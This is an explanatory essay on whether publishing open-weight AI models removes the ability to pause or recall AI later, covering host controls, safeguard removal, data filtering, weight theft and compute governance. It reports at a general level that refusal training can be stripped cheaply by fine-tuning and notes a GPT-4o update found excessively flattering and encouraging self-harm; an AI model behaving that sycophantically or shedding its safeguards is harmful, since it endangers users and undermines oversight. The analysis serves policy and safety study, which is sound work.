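# Open-weight successors and the ability to pause AI later

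## The argument and the terms it uses

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt to training new models, deploying existing ones, or both. Some people want the developers of the strongest models to pause when they cannot show that the next model will be safe. A common reply is that a careful developer should keep going, because less careful rivals would otherwise take its place. One version of that reply concerns rivals who let anyone download their models. Nobody can take a model back from everyone who has copied it, so if such a rival came to lead the field, people who later wanted to stop the strongest AI in the world might no longer be able to.

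### What weights are and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model predicts text well and, with further training, answers questions or writes working code. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs.

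Training a leading model is expensive, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files that can be copied onto ordinary storage. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the size of the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes compressed. Either version fits on one large hard drive. Running the model is harder, because a home computer with a consumer graphics card has far too little memory. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro still needs to own or rent a server full of specialised chips.

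Developers can release more or less of a model, and Bengio and colleagues rank the options on a seven-level scale. Towards the closed end, only the developer and its chosen hosts hold the weights, and users reach the model through an app or through a programming interface that lets their own software send requests to it. Some developers, including OpenAI, also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further for their own purposes. A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can correct it for every user at once, or switch the model off.

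An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can run it on their own or rented machines and fine-tune it without the developer's knowledge. Many people call such models "open source", a phrase that in AI mainly means open weights, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) in People's Daily, the Chinese state newspaper. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and training code, under a licence that restricts users very little. Most published models don't meet that standard because their developers withhold the data and training code. Some developers also attach conditions to the licence. A company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1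 Pro*.

The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters little to whether AI can be halted. Training data and code help outsiders understand or rebuild a model, but the weights are what they need to run and change it. A licence does not restore the developer's control either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes that the licence forbade.

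A developer can also release a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its own services on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they appeared as promised on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. During the roughly twelve days in between, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model as easily as any closed developer.

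### Who publishes weights

Chinese companies led the open-weight field for most of 2026, though the American companies Nvidia and Reflection brought out models of their own, as described in PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. The developers that matter most for the argument are these:

- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, brought out the open-weight V4.1-Flash in September 2026. DeepSeek (2026) presented it as the smallest model of a new family, with a V4.1-Pro still to come.
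- Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, makes Qwen, the most downloaded open-weight family in the world according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.
- Moonshot AI published its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world by number of parameters.
- Z.ai, which also goes by the name Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It published GLM-5.3 after launching it, but it has promised the weights of the newer GLM-5.4 without giving a date, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.
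- Xiaomi, the phone maker, has MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the only large open-weight model to beat DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on cost per task in the comparison that Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* cites.
- Mistral, a French company, made its name with open weights. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues could point to only one published safety framework from Mistral, and it dealt with moderating what users type in.
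- Meta published the Llama models, and many Chinese developers built their own early models on them.

Meta and Alibaba, often cited as the standard examples of open-weight developers, now keep their flagship models closed. Meta switched in April 2026 with Muse Spark (City News Service, *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open*, 2026), and Alibaba followed in November with Qwen4-Max (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Alibaba still publishes the weights of smaller models, including one from the Qwen4 series in December (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

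Companies can also move from closed to open. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the Chinese search company Baidu once kept its models closed but later began to publish the weights of some flagships. A company's record of publishing weights is fairly weak evidence of what it will do with its next model.

### The replaceability argument

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date. The successor is whichever developer would lead if the current leader stopped.

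The replaceability argument is that a leading AI developer that is more careful than its rivals should keep developing AI, because the rivals would carry on if it stopped. One of them would soon pass the point where it stopped. The world would get the same dangerous capabilities a little later, from a less careful company, and the careful developer would no longer have much say in how anyone builds them.

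Özcan and colleagues observe that the industry has no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish, which gives this reasoning some support. One company can publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to publish. The lack of a standard does not show how much less careful the next developer would be.

People usually judge AI companies by how thoroughly they test their models, what safeguards they build in and how candidly they report the results. A 2024 assessment by the Centre for Future Generations found robust protocols at some developers and no structured safety framework at others.

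The open-weight version of the argument adds a different test of a successor, namely whether anyone could still halt or correct its model after release.

Two Chinese models from the autumn of 2026 make a good comparison because their developers report similar precautions. Alibaba says it removed data meant to improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and reports that the final model solves 81% of the problems in one of its own security tests, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. If these companies' accounts are accurate, the two developers were similarly careful, at least about hacking.

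Suppose that in 2027 somebody finds an easy way to get serious help with cyberattacks from both models. Alibaba can change Qwen4-Max for every user or take it offline. Moonshot can change the copy on its own servers and publish a corrected version, but people who have the old files can keep using them. On this test, a conscientious open-weight developer can rank below a sloppy closed one, so the results can differ from ordinary judgments about who is careful.

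### The six steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall published weights, or patch every copy of them.
2. A later pause would therefore not reach those copies.
3. Developers who publish their weights are close enough to inherit the frontier if a careful leader stops.
4. Having inherited it, they would still publish.
5. The lost ability to halt outweighs what openness gives.
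6. So a careful developer has a further reason not to pause.

The argument is that a pause now by one careful developer would make it much harder for companies or governments to pause later, when they have seen more evidence of danger. Economists call the value of being able to change a decision after learning more "option value". In the open-weight version of the argument, pausing now could reduce option value because a careful developer that stops today may leave the frontier to someone whose decisions nobody can undo.

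How much a later pause could achieve depends on what it is meant to stop. A government with authority over an open-weight developer could still order it to stop training its next model, but would find it much harder to end the use of models already on other people's computers. Step 2 is therefore a narrower claim than "no pause would be possible", and treating the two as the same makes the argument look stronger than it is.

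Steps 3 and 4 are forecasts, and the argument needs both. For illustration, a reader who gives step 3 a 50% chance, and step 4 a 50% chance if step 3 holds, ends up with a 25% chance that the successor publishes frontier weights. If either forecast is wrong, the ordinary replaceability argument may still hold, but open weights add nothing to it.

To inherit the frontier, an open-weight developer that was close behind would also have to overtake the remaining closed companies, unless they stopped as well. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep most of their models closed, and if one of them stopped, another would probably lead. Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on how real users' tasks turn out, gives a rough idea of how many closed models are ahead.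 IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first there among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

Step 5 is a value judgement that weighs the benefits of open weights against the ability to halt. Open weights let people use and adapt models that they could never afford to train, let outside researchers look for flaws, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. The value of the ability to halt depends on how likely somebody is to use it in time. If no company or government would ever switch off a dangerous closed model, then losing the ability to do so matters little.

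The conclusion in step 6 is only that there is a further reason not to pause, so someone could accept it and still think the case for pausing is stronger. It also rests on a comparison between two futures, and open-weight developers publish their models in both. DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish their weights while closed developers lead, so a pause by a careful developer would not start that practice. It might change whether the strongest models in the world are ones that nobody can recall.

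## What a developer can no longer do once weights are public

The replaceability argument starts from the claim that nobody can recall published weights or correct every copy of them. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can control it in several ways, and publishing the weights weakens some of these more than others.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do after releasing a model: monitor use, investigate abuse, limit how fast customers send requests, cut customers off, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. They argue that a developer can do none of this to a copy that somebody has downloaded. They are right about downloaded copies, but many people use open-weight models through a company's servers, and that company, which is often not the developer, keeps some control.

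### The host's controls, one by one

Most of the other controls depend on monitoring. Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's computers, so the host can keep records, search them for signs of misuse and trace a suspicious pattern to an account. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine sends the developer nothing. A developer that also sells access to its model, as Moonshot does, can still monitor that service. Developers can also examine the altered versions that people upload to public sites, and guess at hidden misuse from the abuse found on similar hosted models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend these indirect methods but concede that they do not fully make up for the lost monitoring. The concession is notable because Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, produced the framework jointly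 with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

Developers can also hide an identifying mark in a model's weights or in the text it produces. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, compares tracing a model this way to fingerprinting in criminal forensics. A careful person can avoid leaving fingerprints, but investigators still find them useful.

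A developer that hosts its model can also ask customers who they are, turn them away, and close the account of anyone it catches breaking the rules. A developer that publishes the weights can at most ask people to apply before they download, and anyone approved can then pass the files on to others. Companies that rent out access to published models can also refuse customers, which may cover a good deal of use because few people own the hardware to run the largest models. Tse and colleagues regard these companies and the download sites as the main remaining means of control. But the original developer doesn't control them, and a customer refused by one company can try another or rent servers and run the model alone.

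Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. They slow down bulk harm, such as writing fraudulent messages to a million people. Someone who has downloaded the weights is limited only by their hardware. That is a real obstacle for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the added risk from the largest open-weight models. But the developer cannot tighten this limit when it sees a problem, and cheaper chips will loosen it.

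Safeguards come in two kinds, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove both. Some are separate programs that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. A host that learns of a way around them can update them for every customer at once. A developer can publish these programs with the weights, but downloaders don't have to run them. The UK AI Security Institute still considers them worth publishing because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give other companies something to build on.

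Other safeguards are inside the model, chiefly its training to refuse harmful requests. Further training can remove them, and Toh and Jain cite experiments in which this took a few hundred dollars or less. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, and Tse and colleagues describe research in which ordinary, harmless data had this effect. Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to train one themselves, because they can download a version that somebody else has altered and shared. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

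When the fault lies in the model itself, a host can replace it, perhaps without customers noticing. A developer that has published the weights can publish a better version, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. Many will, because newer models tend to be more capable. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers take advantage of this by quickly releasing a safer replacement, so that the harmful model becomes outdated sooner. This should work fairly well, but not on people who want the old model because of its fault.

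Finally, a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer switch the model off. It can shut down its own service and take the files off its download page, but every other copy will keep working. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional", meaning that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Their framework sorts models into zones by risk, and developers are meant to suspend release of models in the worst zone. If a model turns out to belong there after publication, Tse and colleagues propose nothing the developer can do alone, and they pass the problem to download sites, hosting companies and the public.

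### Recall, correction and visibility

Once weights are public, the developer can no longer recall copies, correct them or see what people do with them. These losses differ in how fully anyone can make up for them.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has almost no ability to recall them, but it can still get corrections to some users. Suppose a group of hospitals builds a tool on a published model, and the developer then discovers that the model confuses the names of certain drugs. The hospitals want the correction, but they will get it only if someone there hears about it, tests the new version and installs it, which may take a day or a year. Tse and colleagues worry about this sort of case because a large share of other companies' products are built on a few published models, so one uncorrected flaw can appear in many places at once. Better warnings and quick updates by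 hosting companies could reduce the problem a lot.

A developer that cannot see how people use its model may never learn that something needs correcting. Casper and colleagues write that researchers also struggle to weigh the model's benefits against its harms or to work out where to intervene. Deciding whether to publish the next model's weights then becomes harder too, because nobody knows how much harm the last model did.

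The ability to recall the weights is the loss that matters most to the argument about pausing. Unlike a correction, which only has to reach people who want it, a halt has to reach people who would rather continue. The first step of the argument would therefore still hold even if every responsible user installed every update within hours.

### Taking down the files and enforcing the licence

The obvious way to undo publication is to delete the files from the site that offers them. Hugging Face and other sites can do this, and Bengio and colleagues think it significantly hinders casual wrongdoers, who may not know where else to look. It doesn't affect people who have already saved the files or posted them elsewhere. One surviving copy is enough to make any number of others, so the effect of a takedown depends heavily on how quickly it happens and how popular the model is. Taking down an obscure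 model an hour after posting it may come close to a recall. If thousands of people download a famous model on the first day, a takedown will reduce how many more people get it, which is useful but much less than a halt.

A licence governs what people may do with the files but doesn't remove any copies. A large company with lawyers and a reputation will probably stop using a model if its licence forbids the use. To enforce the licence, however, the developer has to know who is breaking it, and it lost most of its means of finding out when it published the weights. Tse and colleagues cite a 2026 study of download sites that found that when people alter a model and upload the result, the new version doesn't reliably carry the original's restrictions. Someone who downloads a later version may therefore never have seen them. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone preparing a serious crime,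 who already risks more serious legal consequences.

### A rollback and a publication by the same company

OpenAI makes a good comparison because it released both open-weight and closed models in 2025, which avoids having to account for differences in how careful two companies are. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Casper and colleagues write that outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to do anything.

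In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote about the model, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. One company's machines may download the same files repeatedly, so downloads don't equal users, but there are clearly far more copies than anybody could track down. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch.

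The rollback also shows the limits of a host's control, because it came after the faulty version had reached the public and depended on somebody noticing the fault. A host can withdraw a model to shorten harm that people know about, but this does little about harm that nobody has detected.

OpenAI had to test how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could be before releasing its weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, it fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes, to see how dangerous other people could make it, and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) gives less reassuring details from the same tests. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage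 points below OpenAI's leading closed model. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights could add new capabilities in this area, though open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot already did about as well. Its decision to release them may well have been reasonable, but the company could not reverse it if later evidence pointed the other way.

Toh and Jain describe a further weakness of testing before publication. The tests cover only the developer's original model. Other people then fine-tune it, combine it with other models or build it into software that acts on its own, and nobody has to test the results, so a good score for the original is rather weak evidence about what is made from it.

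A developer can keep its controls for longer by releasing a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first let chosen security partners try the model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Staging helps with faults that are found within weeks, while the developer can still withdraw the model, but some uses of a model take people months to discover.

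Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should accept less danger from a model than closed developers do. A closed developer can judge a model with its filters and monitoring in place, but an open-weight developer should judge it by the worst that a skilled and well-funded group could turn it into. If developers took this advice, some models that are acceptable behind an interface would be too dangerous to release as open weights.

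### Having the controls and using them

A company that can stop a model may still decide not to. The GPT-4o rollback is fairly weak evidence that it would, because OpenAI swapped one version for another and kept its customers. Withdrawing its best model without a replacement would have cost it revenue and sent some customers to competitors.

Zhang mentions a costlier decision, Anthropic's choice not to release its Mythos model to the general public because of cybersecurity concerns. An open-weight developer can also decline to release a model, but closed weights let Anthropic give a restricted group access while remaining able to end that access.

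Most leading developers have published policies that commit them to act if a model reaches a specified level of danger. For instance, if tests show that a model could help people build biological weapons, the developer must add safeguards or restrict access. Zhang considers the effectiveness of these policies largely untested and doubts they would hold under pressure. Competition between companies and between countries discourages any one developer from holding back. The tests may also be inconclusive, so a company that waits for clear proof before it stops a model could wait a very long time. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that its models had reached the next level of danger.

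Some of the controls are also less reliable than they look, since researchers have removed safeguards from closed models too, through the fine-tuning services that some developers offer. Toh and Jain reply that the provider can at least detect this and cut the customer off, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. That seems right, as long as the provider monitors for it.

These doubts make the loss from publishing weights smaller. If a closed developer has a one-in-five chance of withdrawing a model when it should, publishing the weights gives up a one-in-five chance of a halt. Someone who puts the chance at one in fifty will think little is lost.

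A reluctant company can change its mind, though. New managers may arrive, customers may revolt after an accident, insurers may refuse to cover it, or a government may order it to act. Any of these could lead a company to use a control it already has, but none would create control over copies on other people's machines. So a low chance that today's companies would use such a control is a poor guide to the chance that somebody eventually would, which is what matters for a pause years from now.

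### Stolen weights

Closed weights give this advantage only while no one else has them. A stolen model would be as impossible to recall as a published one. It would probably also be better, since the leading closed models are on average more capable than open ones. Bengio and colleagues note that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to release models with some care.

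Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state that stole a model would have every reason to keep quiet about it, and intruders have broken into leading AI companies in other ways, including into Microsoft's email systems. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while others have made no public commitment. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The industry could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years.

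Theft and publication differ in who ends up with the model. A government that steals weights will probably want to keep them to itself, so the model has two holders instead of an unlimited number. A pause would then need both the thief and the developer to agree, which is difficult but conceivable. If the thief posts the files online, this difference disappears. Either way, a closed developer may believe it can still withdraw a model when it can't.

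This means that keeping the frontier with a closed developer preserves the ability to halt AI only to the extent that the developer's security is good. A careful company with poor security could protect that ability less well than the replaceability argument assumes.

### Safeguards built in before publication

Since controls applied from outside the model fail after publication, researchers have tried to build protection into the weights themselves. The best-supported method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Further training can remove a model's refusals fairly easily because the model still has the knowledge, but if it never learned the subject, someone has to teach it.

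In the main experiment, described in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all of the text. For the others, the team filtered out documents about biology that could bear on weapons. A simple program first flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the strictest version, the team removed all of these. In a gentler version, the team used a small language model to recheck some of them and restored the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

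The team measured the effect with exam questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. When the team then trained them on the missing material, the filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. This resistance is useful because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm.

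The strength of this protection depends on what an attacker lacks. Three hundred million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of what the models were originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has the right text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting the text would be the harder part. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to gather. So filtering may hold back somebody with a little money and no expertise, but it would not hold back a government laboratory.

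Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models for tasks like predicting what a mutation will do. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. These predictions normally improve as models get larger. When the team left out the viral proteins, that improvement was only 36% of its usual size for viruses, but 99% for everything else. Filtering therefore worked quite well at limiting one ability while preserving the others, but restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model.

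It is not yet known whether filtering would work better on much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It tested removing individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a document can be mostly safe but contain a few revealing sentences. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents only lowered its performance to about that of an unfiltered model trained with roughly 1/30 of the compute.

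The figure of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned from its filtered training data. It does not mean that teaching the model medicine afterwards would take 7,000 times as much effort. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was about ten times as robust to such teaching as a leading method for making a trained model forget, which is much closer to the result in *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has over 1,500 times as many weights as their largest model, so the trend may not hold at that size.

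*DETER* (2026) describes an attempt to go beyond filtering by also training a model to be worse at predicting medical text. With filtering alone, the largest model in the experiment needed 0.1 million tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. With the additional training, it needed 2.09 million, about twenty times as many but still only 0.01% of the text used in its original training. These totals are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the experiments define recovery differently. *DETER* measures how well a model predicts articles, while *Deep Ignorance* measures whether it can answer difficult questions. Both experiments indicate that filtering increases the amount of training needed to restore the missing knowledge, but that this amount is still small.

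A filtered model can also use information that people give it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models answered well. They point out that someone who can find such passages could also read them without help, so the model may add little. It may add more when it can explain long, technical material. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the dangerous subject, made the models worse at using such passages. No combination of safeguards the team tried withstood both further training and supplied documents.

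Casper and colleagues judge that filtering training data works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow topics within a field, or for attitudes such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. They also cite a test in which the filtering that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking may be the most difficult case, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The modest drop in Kimi K3.1 Pro's security score after Moonshot removed cybersecurity data is consistent with that difficulty.

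Filtering training data would not replace the ability to halt, even if nobody could undo the filtering. A developer has to choose what to remove before training begins, so filtering can only protect against dangers the developer has already thought of. People who want to keep the option of a later pause are largely worried about unforeseen dangers.

The closest proposal to a real off switch is to encrypt the weights so that a model runs only after someone with authority unlocks it. Tse and colleagues find the idea promising but say nobody has yet demonstrated it on a model near the frontier. If users needed the developer's permission each time they ran such a model, they could download the files but would depend on the developer much as the customers of a closed model do.

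## Which kinds of pause survive publication

The second step of the replaceability argument is that a later pause would not reach published copies of a model. That matters more for some kinds of pause than for others. A government might want to stop developers from training the next, stronger model, or stop people from using or improving a model that already exists. Or it might want to stop AI from doing AI research, for fear that AI systems would help build their own successors faster than anyone could check them.

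Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, draw similar lines between limits on training a model, running it and improving it after training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and want governments to build the ability to call a halt. If dangerous models already exist, they point out, limits on training matter less and governments have to control how people run the models. Publication changes who would have to cooperate:

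| What the pause stops | Who must comply while weights are closed | Who must comply after publication | What could enforce it after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next, stronger model | The few developers with large clusters of chips | Much the same developers | Chip controls and data centre inspections |
| Using the existing model | The developer and its chosen hosts | Every host and everyone with a copy | Orders to hosts and download sites, but little against private copies |
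| Improving the existing model | The developer, and customers it allows to fine-tune | Anyone with a copy and some computing power | Chip controls for large training runs, and very little for small ones |
| Using the existing model for AI research | The developer and customers it can monitor | Anyone who can run a copy for long periods | Chip controls, as far as the research needs many chips |

### Training the next model

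Publishing a model's weights does not give anyone the means to train a better one. Frontier training takes very large numbers of specialised chips, connected in data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Amazon published its first open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. The company says in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* that it trained the model on large clusters in its own cloud. People who download Ergo get the trained model but not the clusters used to train it.

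A government that wants to stop such training can therefore act on the chips, which only a few dozen advanced factories make. According to Barnett and colleagues, governments face no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or checking that a chip factory has shut down, but chips that report their location or enforce limits on their own use don't yet exist even as working prototypes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes combining tools of this sort into a "Compute Pause Button", which would block dangerous training runs by cutting off access to computing power.

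Publication weakens a training pause a little. A company that starts from a published model can skip the most expensive part of the work and improve the model on a smaller cluster. A limit on the size of new training runs would not cover this unless it also counted the computing used to train the original model.

Limits based on training compute also become less useful over time, whether or not anyone publishes weights. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and a former US rule required reports above 10^26. Toh and Jain note that these thresholds become less reliable guides to a model's abilities as training methods improve. The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 by 2030. A training pause that involves a handful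 of companies today could involve dozens by then.

A training pause would probably require both the United States and China to agree, and they may never do so. But they would face the same difficulty if every model were closed.

### The machines that run a published model

How far a government could stop people from using a published model depends on what it takes to run one. The main requirement is memory, which is easy to estimate. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights. In its most compressed version each weight takes about 4 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights should need

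1.1 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 550 billion bytes, or 550 gigabytes.

The actual download is 626 gigabytes, according to eTeknix, probably because the files also contain scaling factors and some weights stored more precisely. The download is 1,170 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and 2,220 at 16 bits.

To answer quickly, a computer needs all of Ergo's weights in the memory of its AI chips. An Nvidia H200, a common data centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. The 4-bit version of Ergo fits on one such server, with about 500 gigabytes left for the text it is working on. The 8-bit version is slightly too large for one server and needs two. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* lists 16 H200s as the minimum for an earlier Moonshot model of about the same size, at 8 bits and with long inputs, which supports this estimate. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights for each word or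 piece of a word, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). That saves a lot of calculation but very little memory, because the next word may need different weights.

Larger models need more hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, as many as its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro. It barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models. But people soon got it working on older hardware. In Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes running it on two H200 servers. The day after publication, Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, had it answering questions on 32 H100s, which are older still and together cost $64 an hour to rent.

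At that price, a copy running continuously costs about $560,000 a year. Few individuals could pay this, but it is a modest sum for a medium-sized company and trivial for a government. Someone who needs the model for an afternoon would pay a few hundred dollars.

Renting is also easy to arrange. Spheron, Northflank and Thunder Compute have all published advice on the hardware that Kimi K3 needs, and GMI Cloud's *Kimi K3* (2026) is written for companies that want to use the model. Including Hyperstack, five rental companies are seeking users of this one model. The number of companies that serve models of this size must be higher, since the five don't include Moonshot itself or giants such as Amazon. But there are still far fewer hosts than users, and hosts can be traced through their addresses, bank accounts and large electricity bills.

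### When a home computer is enough

This bottleneck will not last if ordinary computers can soon run equally capable models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, published in July 2025, scored 53 on a combined index of tests, while OpenAI's o1, among the best models available in December 2024, scored 52. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so these models may lag further behind in real use.

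Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes no newer measurement of this delay as of late October 2026. The other evidence from 2026 is informal. A post by Yuchen Jin, shared on X by ℏεsam (2026), describes a gaming PC running DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. The model produced about 24 tokens a second, faster than most people read. It needs about 142 gigabytes of memory and the PC's graphics card has 32, so most of the weights must have been in the computer's slower main memory.

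Jin predicts that by the end of 2027 a gaming PC will run a model as good as Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model from mid-2026. Even this enthusiast's forecast implies a delay of about a year and a half. *The Inference Shift*, a personal newsletter, gives a plausible reason for a longer delay. The best open-weight models keep getting bigger, even though the cost of running a model of any fixed quality is falling quickly. Its example of a large model for home use, DeepSeek-V3 on a $5,600 computer, has less than a quarter as many weights as Kimi K3. Epoch's figure of a year or less may therefore now be too short for the best models, though nobody seems to have measured the delay as carefully since.

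The trillion-weight models stay the same size during this time, while newer, smaller models catch up with them in capability. Somebody has to train and publish the newer models, so a pause on training would slow this down, at least if it also covered smaller training runs. A government that could halt training would therefore have longer to act through hosting companies.

Once home computers can run a dangerous model, a government that wants to stop its use has to control home computers. Barnett and colleagues count such control among the least developed tools on their list. They hope a halt could leave consumer machines alone, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

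### What governments can order

Until then, a government can limit use by ordering download sites to remove the files, forbidding hosting companies to offer the model, and restricting sales of the chips that run it. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the United States should ban open-weight models that fail a safety review. Such a ban would reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He thinks the main gap is facilities and users abroad, and he proposes to close it through cooperation, above all with China.

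He is largely right about people who don't yet have the model, but he overlooks anyone who saved the files before the ban and owns a server, since they need neither a download site nor a large cloud company. A hosting company that sells access to Kimi K3 by the word knows which model it is running and can stop, but one that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers run on them. To enforce a ban, it would have to inspect their work or infer it from measurements such as power use, and many customers would object.

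American policy on open-weight models is unsettled. MacCarthy reported in August 2026 that the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently left them out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. In December, ABC Money reported that officials were considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Those restrictions would depend on a model's origin, so they would not cover a dangerous American model.

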